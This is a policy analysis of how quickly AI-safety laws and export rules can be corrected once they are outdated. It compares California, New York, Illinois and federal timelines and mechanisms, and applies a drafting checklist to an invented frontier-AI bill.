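The formal procedure can take up only a small part of the time needed to correct an outdated rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access to AI chips on November 16, 2026, and that it took effect three days later. Comments stay open until January 19, 2027. But the House had voted in January 2026 to close the gap that the rule addresses, so officials had known of it for at least ten months. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited".

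BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, rather than the officials who issued it (BIS 2026). A statute can shorten an agency's procedure, but the agency may still have to wait for other parts of the government to decide.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts were still valid. An agency can stop enforcing a bad rule immediately, but companies can't be sure what the law requires until the agency changes the text.

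### From signature to duty

California lawyers distinguish a statute's effective date, when it comes into force, from its operative date, when people have to follow it, as Capitol Weekly's *Effective versus operative dates of statutes* explains. The operative date can be later, and it is the one that matters for correction time.

| Law and duty | Signed or filed | Duty begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
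| California SB 53, main duties | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 94 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from the first signature | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 378 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from the final signature | March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 280 days |
| Illinois, incident reports | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 179 days |
| Illinois, safety frameworks and audits | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2028 | 544 days |
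| Federal chip rule, new exports | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 3 days |
| Federal chip rule, data centers already serving Chinese companies | November 16, 2026 | February 17, 2027 | 93 days |

The California dates are in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) reports the first New York signing, and Davis Polk (2026) reports the second. Dougherty (2026) reported on the Illinois signing, and the Illinois General Assembly's text sets the start dates.

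The delay before SB 53 took effect follows California's default. Under *Government Code section 9600*, as published by Public.Law, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day period, while an urgency statute takes effect immediately. An urgency statute needs two-thirds of each chamber. SB 53 would have met that threshold, with 59 of 80 votes in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy, and 29 of 40 in the Senate. A correction passed as an urgency statute with similar support could take effect on the day the governor signs it.

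New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce the agreed changes separately. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the second bill to January 6. Hochul signed it 80 days later, but most of the decisions were made in the six months before she signed the original bill.

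Even this quick correction may have come slightly late. Under its original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was to take effect on the 90th day after it became law. Counting from December 19, that was March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the postponement, so the old duties may have formally applied in between.

Illinois left the longest gap between signing its law and applying its requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the gap gives developers time to build compliance programs and coordinate them with those for California and New York. This is a good reason to delay audits, since developers have to find qualified auditors with no financial ties to them. It is a weaker reason to delay the safety frameworks, because California required them 94 days after signature and most large developers already had them.

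Because of the delay, large developers releasing a frontier model in Illinois must summarize the risk assessments they made under their frameworks from January 2027, even though the act doesn't require a framework until 2028. Developers that already have one for California can use it, so the mistake will probably do little harm.

Illinois better accommodates companies that first qualify as large developers after the audits begin, giving them 90 days before the audit duty applies. If the legislature lowered the threshold after that point, newly covered companies would get the same 90 days without a new transition clause.

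### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Correction time | Accountability | Resistance to court challenge | Expertise needed | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | 9–61 months | High, through recorded votes | High, unless it violates the constitution | Enough to draft and check one bill | The bill never gets a vote |
| Commission, then statute | 17–91 months | High at the vote, lower while experts set the options | Same as for a statute | High, but temporary and mostly from outside | The models change before the legislature acts |
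| Notice and comment | 14–37 months | Moderate, through a public record and legislative oversight | Good if the statute clearly grants the power and the agency answers objections | High and permanent | The rule takes years |
| Interim final rule | 4–26 months | Low at first | Weak, unless the statute allows the shortcut | High and available at once | A court or a new administration removes the rule |
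| Yearly review that only recommends | 8–60 months | High, because legislators decide | Same as for a statute | Moderate, for a small review team | Legislators ignore the report |
| Four-year sunset | 9–78 months | High if members examine the text | High while the law lasts | High just before the deadline | Congress copies the old text or lets the law lapse |

A commission is too slow for changing a single number in a rule, but it makes more sense when lawmakers don't yet know what to require of developers. An interim final rule is the best choice for an urgent change to a number, provided the statute authorizes it and requires the agency to finish an ordinary rule afterwards. The legislature should make any changes to developers' duties, even if that takes longer.

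### Combinations that help and combinations that clash

A yearly review works much better when the reviewer can change the number. Suppose the regulator must publish a decision every March and needs six months to draft it, take comments and finish. Six months would be faster than any rule in GAO's sample, but routine updates can move this quickly. Medicare, for example, usually proposes doctors' payment rates in July and publishes the final ones in November. Noticing that the number is outdated takes 1 to 7 months, the next round begins 0 to 12 months later, and the decision and 90 days' notice add 9 months. Correction therefore takes 10 to 28 months, compared with 8 to 60 when the reviewer can only recommend a change.

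Light duties for models below the main threshold also help, because they let officials notice sooner when a rule is outdated. If developers had to register every model above 10²⁵ FLOP and report its test results, officials would learn of the cheaper method within about a month. This would take six months off the slow total for most of the mechanisms and add little burden for developers.

An interim final rule can also have its own sunset. It could expire after 12 months unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version, which would give the public an answer by a known date. If the agency lacked the staff to meet that deadline, the old threshold would return.

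A state can also rely on a federal correction. Illinois's emergency management agency can accept equivalent federal reporting and audit rules by listing them on its website, while New York's office must adopt a regulation to accept federal incident-reporting rules. Neither can use this power to extend its state's law to models trained with less compute, because both statutes fix the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

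A short sunset can make it harder to build a competent regulator. An engineer may not leave a secure job for an office whose powers end in three years, and those who do join may start looking for other work after two. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which helps fund staff, but those fees would end if the laws expired. The legislature would do better to make the office permanent and let only its strongest power expire. Even then, a company might challenge that power in court and hope it expires before the judges rule.

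Long waits also use up short terms. A four-year law with an 18-month wait can produce at most 30 months of evidence.

Illinois's first review has a similar problem. Large developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028, but the act doesn't say in which month. A developer that hires one in autumn 2028 could receive its report after January 1, 2029, when the state's first recommendations are due. Moving that deadline to July 2029 would let officials read a full year of audits first.

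### A checklist, applied to an invented bill

Suppose a governor signs this bill on July 1, 2027, in a state where ordinary laws take effect on January 1, as in California:

> Section 1. "Advanced model" means an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Section 2. The developer of an advanced model shall take appropriate steps to prevent catastrophic harm, under standards that the Office of AI Safety shall publish. Section 3. There is an Office of AI Safety in the Department of Commerce. Section 4. By January 1, 2030, the Office shall recommend any changes to section 1. Section 5. Section 2 applies from January 1, 2029. This Act expires on December 31, 2030.

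| Question | Sign of a bad answer | The invented bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger should the definition track? | The bill gives a number without a purpose | Bad: "catastrophic harm" has no definition |
| Who has tested the final wording on real systems? | Nobody, or only the companies it covers | The text can't answer this, so ask the sponsors |
| Who would learn of a dangerous model just outside the definition? | Only covered developers report anything | Bad: nobody has to report |
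| Who can change the number, and in which direction? | Only the legislature, or a regulator that can only raise it | Bad: only the legislature |
| How long would a slow correction take? | Longer than the number is likely to stay accurate | Bad: the correction could arrive after the law expires |
| Can developers comply on the first day? | The duty depends on standards that may not exist by then | Bad: the start date is fixed, but the standards have no deadline |
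| Does each duty start as soon as it reasonably can? | One late date for everything | Bad: even simple precautions wait 18 months |
| Can the regulator hire the people it needs? | The bill creates an office without money or competitive pay | Bad: the office gets one sentence |
| Will the review have evidence, and leave time to act on it? | The report is due before any results, or just before the deadline | Mixed: a year of duties comes first, but developers don't have to submit results |
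| What happens if the legislature doesn't vote? | Every duty ends at once | Bad: the whole act expires |

If the cheaper method appeared in March 2028, the office could wait until January 2030 to recommend a lower threshold. Even if the legislature passed the change that summer, it would take effect on January 1, 2031, 34 months after the method appeared and one day after the act expired, so the lower threshold would never apply to anyone.

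The sponsors could fix most of this with a few additions. The bill should define the danger and require developers to register models above 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days of signature. It should also require the office to decide every year whether to raise, lower or keep the main threshold, and let the office make the change itself. Fees on large developers could pay for the office's staff. Section 2 should take effect a set time after the office publishes its standards, and the office should have a deadline for publishing them. A review should replace the expiry date, because none of the bill's powers is dangerous enough to justify letting all its duties lapse. With these changes, a correction would take 10 to 22 months if the state's rulemaking takes the same six months.
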